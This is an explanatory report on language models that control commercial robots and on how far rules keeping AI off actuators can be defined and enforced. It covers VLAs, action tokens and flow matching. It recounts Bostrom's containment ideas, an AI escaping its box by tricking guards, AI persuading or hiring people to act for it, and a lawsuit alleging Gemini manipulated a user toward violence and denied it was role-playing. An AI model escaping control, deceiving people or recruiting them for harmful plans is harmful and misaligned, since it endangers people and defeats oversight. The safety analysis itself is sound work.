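# Language models in commercial robots and how long AI can be kept off actuators

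## Robots, language models and the idea of keeping AI off actuators

An actuator is a part that turns a signal into physical motion or force. Examples include the electric motor in a robot's elbow, the gripper at the end of its arm, and a valve in a water main that opens on a command from a control room. A robot's cameras, computers and software can push, lift or crush things only through actuators. Actuator withholding is the proposal to deny an AI system direct control of actuators as a safety measure, by policy, contract, law or custom. Writers on advanced AI discussed the idea years before any AI could have made much use of a robot. But companies are now putting language models, and models built from them, in control of warehouse machines, factory arms, humanoids and household robots.

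### How language models came into robotics

A conventional industrial robot follows a program that a person wrote for one job. To make an arm move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, for example, an engineer steers it with a handheld control to each position it will need, saves the positions, and writes instructions for moving between them and for opening and closing the gripper. The robot's controller then works out the angle of every joint and corrects the motors many times a second to keep the arm on its path. If a box arrives turned sideways, the gripper may miss it, or a sensor may trip and stop the line. Such an arm can injure someone who stands in the way, so factories put fences around it, but the engineer has decided in advance every motion it is supposed to make.

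More flexible robots divide the work among several programs. Perception software estimates where objects are, planning software finds a path that avoids collisions, and control software drives the motors along that path. A *robot policy* is any program or trained model that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Until recently, each policy did only one task. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a mid-2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, gives the examples of one policy that stitches wounds and another that climbs stairs.

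The *foundation model* changed this. It is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may now be weaker than one that anyone can download, so a rule that applies only to frontier models will cover different models each year.

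Two further kinds of model matter for robots. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can identify which objects in a photograph of a cluttered table belong in the dishwasher, but it does not move them. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and a spoken or written instruction and produces robot movements. Developers often make a VLA by further training a VLM on recordings of people operating robots remotely, until it produces movement commands instead of words.

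Early attempts to have language models run robots went badly. The Physical AI Safety Institute attributes this to the models' weak grasp of space and physics, and partly to a shortage of training data. It says this began to change in late 2023, when startups and established AI companies began spending billions of dollars on foundation models for robots and collecting thousands of hours of robot data. The aim is a robot that someone can place in an unfamiliar room and tell to "tidy the kitchen". Because nobody has written out the steps for that kitchen, the model has to choose them, including what the arm touches and how it moves around anyone standing nearby.

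### The idea in writing on confined AI

The proposal to keep AI off actuators comes from a literature about systems much more capable than today's robots. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They wanted a way to use an AI that was more intelligent than people, and whose goals might be flawed, without giving it the power to pursue those goals. They did not regard the restriction as a solution, and wrote that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

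Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the three, developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an AI has a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it, and an actuator through which it affects the world. "Actuator" here is broader than in robotics and covers any output channel, including text on a screen or a trade on a stock exchange, but actuator withholding concerns only physical actuators.

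Bostrom then distinguished two ways to "box", or confine, an AI. Physical containment puts the system in an enclosure and removes devices, such as robotic arms, that it could use to escape. The enclosure may also need to be metal to block radio signals, because a computer can generate radio waves by moving electrons in its own processor, and those waves might operate equipment outside. Bostrom thought physical containment simple but prone to such vulnerabilities, which nobody notices until someone points them out, and he worried that it would make people feel safer than they were. Informational containment restricts what the AI can learn and communicate, in the extreme case by allowing only typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers.

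He also saw that confinement makes an AI less useful and, according to IEET's summary, remarked that some sponsors and developers may not tolerate the loss. That was a side issue in 2014, when the debate was mostly about whether a box could hold a superintelligence. It is much more central with commercial robots, because the owners themselves are connecting the AI to robot arms.

In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said one way to limit an AI was to deny it "physical manipulators such as robotic arms". He thought such limits could help in the early stages of development, but he did not expect a superintelligence to stay "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". It could escape, for example, by tricking the people guarding it.

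The book's term "genie" fits the new robots better than "oracle" does. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom called an AI a genie if it carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A household robot that tidies the kitchen on request and then waits is a genie in this sense, though its abilities are very limited.

No AI laboratory or government appears to have adopted a general rule against AI control of robots. The idea has stayed in books and papers. People who think robots make AI more dangerous don't always ask for such a rule. The Physical AI Safety Institute, for example, argues that a physical body amplifies AI risk, but it calls for more research on interpreting, aligning and controlling the models that run robots. It was founded to organise that research, so it may overstate the urgency. Anyone who wants to keep AI off actuators would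 therefore have to establish the rule while models are already being connected to robots.

### What a human intermediary adds

The case for keeping AI off actuators is that an AI that can only produce text needs a person to do anything physical for it. The Physical AI Safety Institute calls this a bottleneck and gives the example of a language model that tries to use a weapon, either because someone has hacked it or because its goals have gone wrong. The model would need people to carry out key parts of the work, whereas a sufficiently capable robot could gather the components, assemble them and place the weapon without help.

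People act more slowly than software, which leaves time for someone to notice what is happening. They can also refuse, and if a supervisor, a relative or the police question them, their answers may expose the plan while it can still be stopped. A robot that executes a command from the same model provides none of these safeguards unless its designers have built in an equivalent.

Physical acts are also hard to take back. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warn that giving AI a body may make it much harder to undo its actions, test it in isolation and shut it off. An operator can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can restore a crushed hand, so a pause before the act matters more with machines than with most software.

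The argument assumes that the person acting on the model's output does not want to cause harm. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom allowed that someone might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. A user who already plans harm needs no persuading, so the assumption can fail however clever the AI is. Keeping the model off robots denies that user a robot's physical help, but the user can still act on the plan.

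The main objection to keeping AI off actuators is that people are a kind of actuator too, and an AI can reach them through text. It might persuade someone, as in Bostrom's gatekeeper example, or hire someone. A system that can send messages and payments could order a courier to move a package, and the courier would have no reason to question the order. It could also deceive several people by giving each a small job that looks harmless on its own. Robots are still clumsy, which strengthens the objection for now. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that today's frontier systems could more easily get people to act for them than achieve the same thing with a robot. If so, keeping these systems off robots currently leaves them the easier way to act in the physical world.

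### The allegation about Gemini and the Miami airport

A lawsuit now before a US federal court contains an alleged example of an AI working through a person. On March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company Alphabet over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) describes the complaint in detail. Jonathan began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. According to the complaint, the conversations turned over about six weeks into a romance and then a conspiracy involving federal agents and secret missions.

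On September 29, 2025, a Florida man drove to a site near Miami International Airport carrying knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly instructed him to intercept a truck, stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the site as a storage area and the supposed cargo as a humanoid robot. No truck came, and he went home. He killed himself a few days later, and the complaint attributes his suicide to Gemini's encouragement as well.

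Google disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. According to the complaint, when Gavalas asked whether they were in a role play, the chatbot said no. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). No trial has tested the father's account.

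If the account is right, it gives the intermediary argument less support than its advocates suggest. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites the case and concludes that if Gemini had been running a robot, the human bottleneck would not have prevented real harm. But according to the complaint, the human did not prevent it in Miami either. Although the headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) says that Gavalas "resisted" the call for violence, the article reports that he went armed to look for a truck that never appeared. A robot sent to the same address would not have found the truck either.

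Because the chatbot needed a human to act for it, it had to hold a man's attention for weeks, which left time to intervene and logs of the exchanges. According to the father's complaint, Google recorded 38 "sensitive query" flags for messages about self-harm and violence, but none of them led the company to restrict the account or step in.

The case also falls well short of showing that a language model will form a plan and recruit people to carry it out. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out in a note to its discussion that the behaviour arose from a long exchange with one person, and that it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals without a long exchange. It adds, reasonably, that home robots will have long exchanges with people too.

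### Why a weak barrier may still be worth keeping

Defenders of keeping AI off actuators can accept most of this and still want the restriction. A lock that can be picked still slows burglars down, and some give up. Bostrom similarly thought that early-stage limits could help for a while even if they did not last.

How much protection comes from a plan needing people to carry it out depends on what those people do when they refuse. Suppose a harmful plan needs five people, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing in a way that ends it. The plan would get past all five only about a third of the time, even though each person would usually let it through.

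But an AI that talks to a great many people can keep looking for one who agrees. If one person in a hundred would go along with a request, a system that asks 300 people has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so refusal alone gives little protection. If each of the 300 also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request to someone who acts on it, the chance of no such report is about one in five million. These numbers are invented, and real people do not decide independently of one another, but they illustrate how much reporting can add to refusal. The strength of the human barrier depends on whether refusals reach someone who can shut the system down or disappear, as the 38 flags allegedly did.

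The reply also depends on how good the robots are. As long as an AI can do more through a person it has persuaded than through a robot, keeping it off robots has little downside and little benefit. The restriction becomes more valuable as robots improve, but that is also when their owners will be least willing to disconnect the models that run them. Possible restrictions range from forbidding a language model any influence over a motor to barring only the most capable models from a short list of machines, such as weapons. Which of these can still be kept, and for how long?

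## Deciding what a restriction would cover

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picks metal brackets out of bulk bins and places them in containers in the order the line needs them. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that one model keeps track of the workflow while a vision-language-action (VLA) model moves the arms and hands.

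Two people who both support a policy of "keep frontier AI off actuators" could disagree about whether it forbids this robot, because the model that tracks the workflow doesn't move anything itself, and the model that moves the arms may not count as frontier. To turn the phrase into a rule, somebody has to decide which models it covers, which machines, which kinds of influence over those machines, and which exceptions to allow.

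### Models, machines, influence and exceptions

A rule can define the models it covers by ancestry or by ability. An ancestry test covers anything a developer made from a language model. Inspectors can apply it wherever developers disclose what they built on. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the underlying model. The test also needs no update when a stronger model comes out.

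But many of the models that such a restriction would cover are small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that robotics companies mostly use small VLMs to interpret commands and recognise objects, and that a better VLM doesn't usually make the robot move better. The longer version on the Substack ameliakmichael gives two examples: Physical Intelligence's π0 used an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. The argument for withholding actuators is mainly about systems that might form and pursue harmful plans, and a model that only has to recognise a towel is unlikely to do that. This is a reason to restrict only frontier models, provided someone can say which models those are.

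Drafters would also have to choose which machines to cover. A rule that covered every actuator would stop a chatbot from printing a letter, because printers have motors. Drafters could instead set a minimum force or speed, which would exempt printers but still cover Amazon's Hercules warehouse robots, which Amazon says can lift up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms). Or they could list the machines that worry them most. A list is clear, but even a weak arm can be dangerous if it holds something hazardous. The tests 宋 describes for Google's latest VLA include serving food with tongs and pipetting liquids, and the danger of pipetting depends on the liquid.

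Influence is the hardest of the four to define, because a model can affect a motor without sending it any signal. *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), tested several ways for language models to control robots. At the lowest level, the model set the force on each joint. It could also write a program to do that, train a new robot policy by trial and error, or give high-level instructions to an already trained policy. The method mattered as much as the model. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time when it directed the robot arm's movements itself. All the models did much better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed the movements.

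A rule that barred language models only from issuing motor commands would still allow useful planning, and it would apply at the point where software produces motion. The Anthropic results count against this rule because it would forbid motor control, which language models do badly, while permitting the planning they do well.

Some exceptions are hard to refuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends pairing a VLA with an *embodied reasoning model*, a larger VLM that plans a robot's task and calls other software to carry out the movements. This is partly so that the larger model can judge whether an action is safe in context. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. A rule that took the larger model off the robot would remove that check. Drafters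 could let a frontier model stop a robot but leave the restart to a person, although stopping can also cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy load down a staircase. Researchers would also need an exception, because they can't learn how these models behave on robots without connecting some of them.

### Five rules, from strictest to weakest

Different answers to these questions produce very different restrictions. The five below cover most of the range. Their names are this report's own and don't come from any law.

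1. *Full ban*: no model derived from a language model may influence a motor.
2. *Frontier-model ban*: frontier models may neither plan for robots nor move them, while weaker models may do both.
3. *Motor-command ban*: frontier models may plan for robots but may not produce motor commands.
4. *Site-and-task limits*: frontier models may control robots only in listed places, for listed tasks, under force and speed limits.
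5. *Named-actuator ban*: frontier models may not control listed machines, such as weapons, but may control any others.

The order is approximate. The motor-command ban would allow a frontier model to plan for a robot anywhere, but site-and-task limits would allow it to do so only in listed places.

The full ban is the only one that doesn't require a definition of "frontier", and it would stop much of the current work on general-purpose robots. The frontier-model ban would let that work continue with small models. The motor-command ban matches a distinction that already exists in the market. Google DeepMind (2026) offers its text-producing planner to any developer but limits access to the models that output movements to early-access partners.

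Site-and-task limits suit the Mercedes-Benz trial, where the robot does one job in a known place, but not a household robot, which appeals to its owner because it can be asked to do almost anything. A practical advantage of these limits is that the robot's own controller can enforce a cap on force or speed, whichever model is sending the commands. The named-actuator ban costs robot companies the least, so it would probably meet the least resistance, but it gives no protection from a machine left off the list.

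### Six cases

Existing systems, or close relatives of them, show where the rules differ.

The first case is a model from a frontier family, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, that outputs only text but calls a VLA as a tool. A text-only limit is weaker than it sounds, because a call to another program is also text, and Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists code execution among the model's functions. The next case is a small VLA that runs on the robot and outputs movements as numbers, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2.

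In two further cases, the frontier model finishes its work before the robot moves. It may write a controller, as some models did in the Anthropic study, and the robot later runs the code without the model. The model may also label data used to train a robot policy. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) suggests this use for Google's flagship model, which can watch recordings of robots and estimate how far each task progressed.

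The fifth case is a model that directs a warehouse worker through a headset. The last is a non-language model that routes warehouse robots. Amazon Robotics's *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four such models, trained on the positions, goals and interactions of robots in Amazon's warehouses. They predict whether each robot will drive forward, turn, wait, load or unload.

The table applies the rules as worded above, with "influence" in the full ban interpreted broadly to include work that a model did before the robot moved.

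| Case | Full ban | Frontier-model ban | Motor-command ban | Site-and-task limits | Named-actuator ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model from a frontier family calls a VLA | Forbids | Forbids, if the model counts as frontier | Allows | Allows in listed places, for listed tasks | Allows, except on listed machines |
| Small VLA runs on the robot | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
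| Frontier model writes controller code that later runs without it | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear on listed machines |
| Robot policy learns from data that a frontier model labelled | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Model directs a worker through a headset | Allows, unless the worker operates a machine | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, except on listed machines |
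| Model without language routes warehouse robots | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Only the full ban covers the small VLA, although that is the model that sends numbers to the robot. The other four rules leave it out deliberately, on the view that a weak model controlling an arm is a matter for ordinary machine safety.

The controller code is hard to classify under all four rules. Suppose a model writes a controller on Monday and the robot runs it on Friday, when the model is no longer connected. The wording of the rules doesn't settle whether the model planned for the robot, produced its motor commands, or controlled it, and a company would naturally choose the reading that lets it continue.

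The headset case is a commercial example of the earlier objection about human intermediaries. A rule about motors would not cover a worker who picks items off a shelf by hand, however capable the model giving the directions. In an intermediate case, Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a person operating the robot remotely in place of a VLA, so the model chose the steps and the person moved the arm. The full ban would forbid this arrangement, but the motor-command ban would allow it.

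### Rules that are too wide or too narrow

A definition can fail by covering so much that it bans ordinary automation. Amazon built DeepFleet to direct traffic across a fleet of a million robots, and expects it to cut their travel time by 10 per cent. All five rules allow it, but only because they refer to language models or frontier models. Amazon calls it a "generative AI foundation model", and two of the four designs in the paper use a GPT-style network, the type behind many chatbots. A ban on foundation models, generative AI or that type of network would therefore cover DeepFleet, although few people who worry about advanced AI have such software in mind.

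AI-written code raises a similar problem. Treating a program as the act of the model that wrote it would settle the unclear row in the table, but it could also make a conventional arm that stacks boxes on a pallet illegal because an engineer asked a chatbot to tidy up its program. Programmers now use language models for a great deal of their work. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that AI wrote nearly all the code of two well-known AI agent products. Exempting code that a person has reviewed and tested would help, but someone would have to decide how much review is enough.

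A definition can also be so narrow that a trivial redesign avoids it, and the motor-command ban is especially easy to avoid this way. In Rao's demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon controls a small robot arm with commands such as "grasp", "place" and "move by", along with distances, angles and speeds. It can command the gripper to move forward 2.5 centimetres, and other software calculates what each joint must do. The ban would allow this if it defined "motor command" as a signal to a joint.

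A restriction in that narrow sense would also forbid very little that is practical today. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while current language models produce fewer than one.

A stricter motor-command ban might forbid any output that contains a distance, an angle or a speed. A developer could get around this by having the frontier model write "move slightly to the left" and letting a VLA choose the distance. In one of the Anthropic tests, the VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. If a developer removed the options to edit and replace, the frontier model would still approve every movement but technically produce none. The ban could be more useful if it limited how often a frontier model may intervene, for example to one instruction per task. It would then allow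 an order to clear the table but not step-by-step steering.

The frontier-model ban has a different weak point, which is the word "frontier".

### What counts as "frontier" on a robot

Existing laws mostly define frontier models by training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. According to Sexton, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the laws of California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities warrant it.

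Robot models fall far short of these figures. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1 per cent of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It estimates that Figure's Helix, from February 2025, used 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. If a frontier-model ban used the legal definition, it would in practice restrict planners but not VLAs.

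Compute does have real advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company. An Epoch AI article written jointly with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter makes these points, but it also explains why compute is becoming a poorer guide to ability. (Google DeepMind has an interest here, since such thresholds apply to its models.)

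One reason is *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. The technique is now routine, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists compressing big models into small ones among its main uses. A robot company that couldn't use a frontier planner could therefore look for a distilled one that falls under the threshold.

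A fixed compute threshold also keeps covering large models after they are no longer impressive. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU threshold, so the rule could keep GPT-4o off a robot while allowing a newer, smaller and better model. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator could set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far, which would slow this growth but wouldn't solve the problem of distillation.

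Test scores measure ability more directly, and a rule could cover any model above a chosen score. Rao reports that Argon, for example, scores 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial reasoning. But a model's score on its own is a poor guide to what it can do with the software around it. When Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that showed which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was, the model's success on a set of arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent, with no change to the model itself. The test would therefore have to cover the whole system, and an owner who later added a tool would need a new test.

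A fixed score also covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that a model running on a single gaming graphics card can match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although the real gap may be longer because developers tune small models for popular tests. A warehouse could keep such a card next to its robots. If small models keep improving at this pace, a score that only a few models reach today would soon cover many of the small models robotics companies want to use, and the frontier-model ban would become nearly as broad as the full ban.

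The third possibility is to define "frontier" by distance behind the leader, for instance as any model less than five months behind the best one. Which models this covered would depend on who measured the gap and on which tasks. Epoch AI finds that, on its general capability index, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, so they would usually fall under the rule. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months, so by that measure they would be exempt. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because their model's status would depend on what a competitor released next.

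This definition never grows to cover every model, because each one drops out as better ones appear. But a frontier-model ban based on it would only delay each model's use on robots by some months, and the models on robots would keep getting more capable.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what people fear. A waiting period helps if the concern is that the newest models have undiscovered faults, because testers get time to find them before the models are put in machines. It helps much less if the concern is a specific ability, such as planning a theft with several robots, because a model with that ability doesn't become safer when a rival overtakes it. A fixed test of the ability would fit better, even though it would eventually cover small models too.

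## Tracing how a language model comes to move a motor

Whichever models a restriction covers, someone has to enforce it at a particular point between an instruction and a motor. A language model produces *tokens*, the words and fragments of words in its vocabulary, while a motor needs an electric current. Robot developers connect the two in four main ways. We can compare them using a robot arm at a kitchen counter. The arm has seven joints and a gripper, and its owner says "put the cup in the sink".

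On every route, conventional control software still performs the last step, driving each joint to its target angle. The routes differ in how much a language model, or a model built from one, does before that step.

### Choosing a prepared skill

In the simplest method, engineers prepare a set of skills, such as "pick up the cup" and "put the cup in the sink". Each skill has its own program or trained robot policy, and the language model only chooses which skill to run next.

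SayCan, a Google system from 2022, made this choice by multiplying two numbers for each skill. A language model estimated how well the skill suited the request, and a second model, trained on robots' experience, estimated how likely the skill was to work in the current situation. Suppose the language model rates "put the cup in the sink" at 0.6 and "pick up the cup" at 0.3. The gripper is empty, so the second model estimates a 0.02 chance that putting the cup in the sink will work and a 0.9 chance that picking it up will. The products are 0.012 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the cup. The system then adds that step to its record and scores the skills again.

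Newer models do much the same through *function calling*. A developer describes each skill to the model as a function with a name and inputs. The model outputs a call such as "place(cup, sink)", and other software carries it out. In a demonstration by Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 gets Spot, Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by calling the robot's existing walking and arm functions.

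The robot can't do anything that isn't on the menu. If a frying pan is lying on the cup and nobody has prepared a skill for moving pans, the task fails. But even with a short menu, the robot can take actions that nobody requested. *Multi-Agent Robotic Control with Onboard Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a demonstration in which several models jointly control a simulated warehouse robot. If one of them detects an object on the floor, another interrupts the job the operator requested and sends the robot to move the object.

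### Writing a program

A language model can also write code that drives the robot, as Google's Code as Policies showed in 2022. Engineers supply basic functions for finding objects and moving the gripper, and the model combines them. For the cup, it might write:

```
cup = find("cup")
sink = find("sink")
move_gripper_to(cup.handle)
close_gripper()
move_gripper_to(sink.centre, height=0.15)
open_gripper()
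```

The control software then calculates the joint angles for each line. Code is more flexible than a menu because it can include arithmetic, repetition and conditions. With a few more lines, the program could check whether the cup is full and keep it level if it is, even though nobody wrote a skill for carrying full cups.

It also leaves more room for mistakes. The program above lets go of the cup 15 centimetres above the sink, which may be fine for plastic but not for china. Each function works as its engineers intended, but the model chose the wrong height. A person or a simulator could catch this before the arm moves, because the whole program exists in advance. But the program may also keep running long after the model has finished, which is why the controller-code case was so hard to classify under the five rules.

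### Turning movements into tokens

A VLA produces the movement itself, so it needs no menu or program. A language model can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a joint can turn by any amount, so developers divide each joint's range into numbered bins and assign each bin a token.

The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a popular way to make a language model control a robot. Developers reassign the least-used tokens in a vision-language model's vocabulary as *action tokens*. The model then learns from recordings of remotely operated robots which of these tokens to produce for a camera image and the words "put the cup in the sink".

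Suppose the elbow can turn between −6.4 and +6.4 degrees in one command, and the developers divide this range into 256 bins, a common choice. Each bin is 12.8 ÷ 256 = 0.05 degrees wide. In one recording the elbow turned +2.33 degrees:

- To find the bin, subtract the bottom of the range and divide by the width: (2.33 + 6.4) ÷ 0.05 = 174.6. Dropping the fraction gives bin 174, so the model trains on token 174.
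- When the robot later runs and the model outputs token 174, software converts it to the middle of that bin: −6.4 + 174.5 × 0.05 = 2.325 degrees.

The control software then turns the elbow by 2.325 degrees. The rounding error is at most 0.025 degrees, or about 0.2 millimetres at a gripper half a metre from the elbow.

A complete command for this arm takes eight tokens, one for each joint and one for the gripper. A token's position in the sequence shows which joint it belongs to. Many VLAs instead predict how far the gripper should move and rotate, and leave the joint angles to other software. They bin these movements and rotations in the same way.

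RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, made action tokens well known. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and produced only one to three commands a second. The method's main weakness is speed, because a language model normally needs a full pass through the network to generate each token. At 50 commands a second, the arm in the example would need 400 tokens a second. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid whose five-fingered hand can move in 22 independent ways, so that hand alone would need 1,100 tokens a second at the same rate. Developers have found ways to shorten the sequences, such as Physical Intelligence's FAST method from 2025, which compresses a series of commands into fewer tokens using the same mathematics that JPEG uses for photographs.

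### Adding an action expert

Many newer VLAs avoid the problem by adding an *action expert*, a smaller network that takes the VLM's internal calculations as input and outputs movements as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Developers call the VLM in this arrangement the *backbone*. In Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, a backbone of about 3 billion parameters processes the images and the request, and an action expert of about 300 million produces an action chunk of 50 commands. For the arm in the example, a chunk is 50 × 8 = 400 numbers.

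π0 uses *flow matching*, which trains the expert to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. Training the expert to predict the average of the recorded movements would be simple, but it could cause collisions. If a bottle stands between the arm and the cup, and half the operators reached around its left side and half around its right, the average movement goes straight into the bottle.

The training uses these quantities:

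- *A* is the chunk from the recording, with its 400 numbers.
- *o* is the observation, meaning the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction.
- *ε* is noise, a block of 400 random numbers.
- *τ* is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture of noise and recording.
- *x* = (1 − τ)ε + τA is that mixture. At τ = 0 it is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk.
- *v*(x, τ, o; θ) is the direction in which the network predicts that x should change, and *θ* stands for the network's adjustable weights.

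Training changes the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ v(x, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖² ]

Here A − ε is the direction of the straight line from the noise to the recorded movement. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over all 400 numbers, and E denotes the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

For example, if a chunk holds a single number, the recorded movement is 6 and the noise is −2, then the correct direction is 6 − (−2) = 8. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, so the network receives 0 and should learn to output 8.

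When the robot runs, there is no recording, so the expert starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the direction the network predicts, adding δ × v to x each time. With ten steps, δ is 0.1. If the prediction stayed at 8 in the example, each step would add 0.8 and ten steps would turn −2 into 6. In practice, several recordings could have led to the same mixture, so the network learns an average direction for each point and the path bends. Some starting noise ends in a movement to the left of the bottle and some in a movement to the right, but very little ends in between.

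This method is much faster because ten passes through the small network produce all 400 numbers, whereas the plain token method needs 400 passes through the large one. But the backbone and the expert exchange only internal numbers, so there is no sentence or program between them to read. The Physical AI Safety Institute adds that many techniques for interpreting language models may not work on action experts of a closely related type.

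### Putting a slow planner above a fast model

A VLA handles short instructions well, but a task like "clean up the kitchen" takes many steps. Developers therefore often put a larger, slower model above the VLA to choose the steps and notice when one fails. Google DeepMind introduced its version of this pairing in September 2025 (Parada, 2025).

Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, has the same structure. Its planner, ER 2, is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, though according to Google DeepMind it accepts text, images, video and audio. ER 2 directs a VLA that is also named Gemini Robotics 2. A smaller VLA, On-Device 2, runs on the robot. According to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), On-Device 2 is based on Gemma, Google's family of small models, and takes images, text and the positions of the robot's joints as input.

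In rough outline, ER 2 would process the owner's spoken request about the cup along with video from the robot's camera, then call the VLA with the text "pick up the cup". The VLA would take that text and the current images as input and output motor commands until the gripper holds the cup. Meanwhile, ER 2 would use the video to estimate how far the step has progressed. If the cup slips, ER 2 can repeat the instruction. Otherwise, it would send "put the cup in the sink".

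ER 2 can't move anything until a developer connects it to a system that can. Hansen and Xu explain that developers declare a VLA or a navigation program to the model as a tool, and that ER 2 can work with "any given lower level" VLA. ER 2 could therefore use prepared skills for walking and a VLA for grasping, so one robot may combine several of the four routes.

Google DeepMind released a stronger VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it is the VLA in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Google DeepMind says in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the two kinds of model have specialist roles but "operate as one powerful and versatile system", although a ban on motor commands would have to treat them separately.

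That is possible because the planner and the VLA communicate in words. Figure's humanoid system Helix, from February 2025, also has two levels, but its 7-billion-parameter VLM communicates through a list of numbers that an inspector could not read. The list goes to an 80-million-parameter network that controls the upper body. The VLM updates the list seven to nine times a second and the smaller network issues 200 commands a second, so each update guides roughly 25 commands.

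### Comparing the systems that companies use

The table compares Google's models with systems from other companies. The figures for π0, Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1 are for the first released versions, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

| System | Parameters | Built from | Output | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Undisclosed | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Text, including calls to other software | Google's servers |
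| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | Undisclosed | Gemma | Movements as numbers | On the robot |
| Physical Intelligence π0 (2024) | About 3 billion | An open VLM | Chunks of 50 commands | On the robot or a computer nearby |
| Figure Helix (2025) | 7 billion plus 80 million | An open VLM | 200 commands a second | On the robot |
| Nvidia GR00T N1 (2025) | 2.2 billion | Nvidia's own VLM | Chunks of 16 commands | Wherever the robot maker installs it |
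| Amazon FAR-1 (2026) | 62 billion | A 60-billion-parameter network with image encoders and decoders | Text, images and depth maps | Needs about 62 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter |

π0 is the clearest example of flow matching, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes instructions for adapting it to new tasks. GR00T N1 uses the method too.

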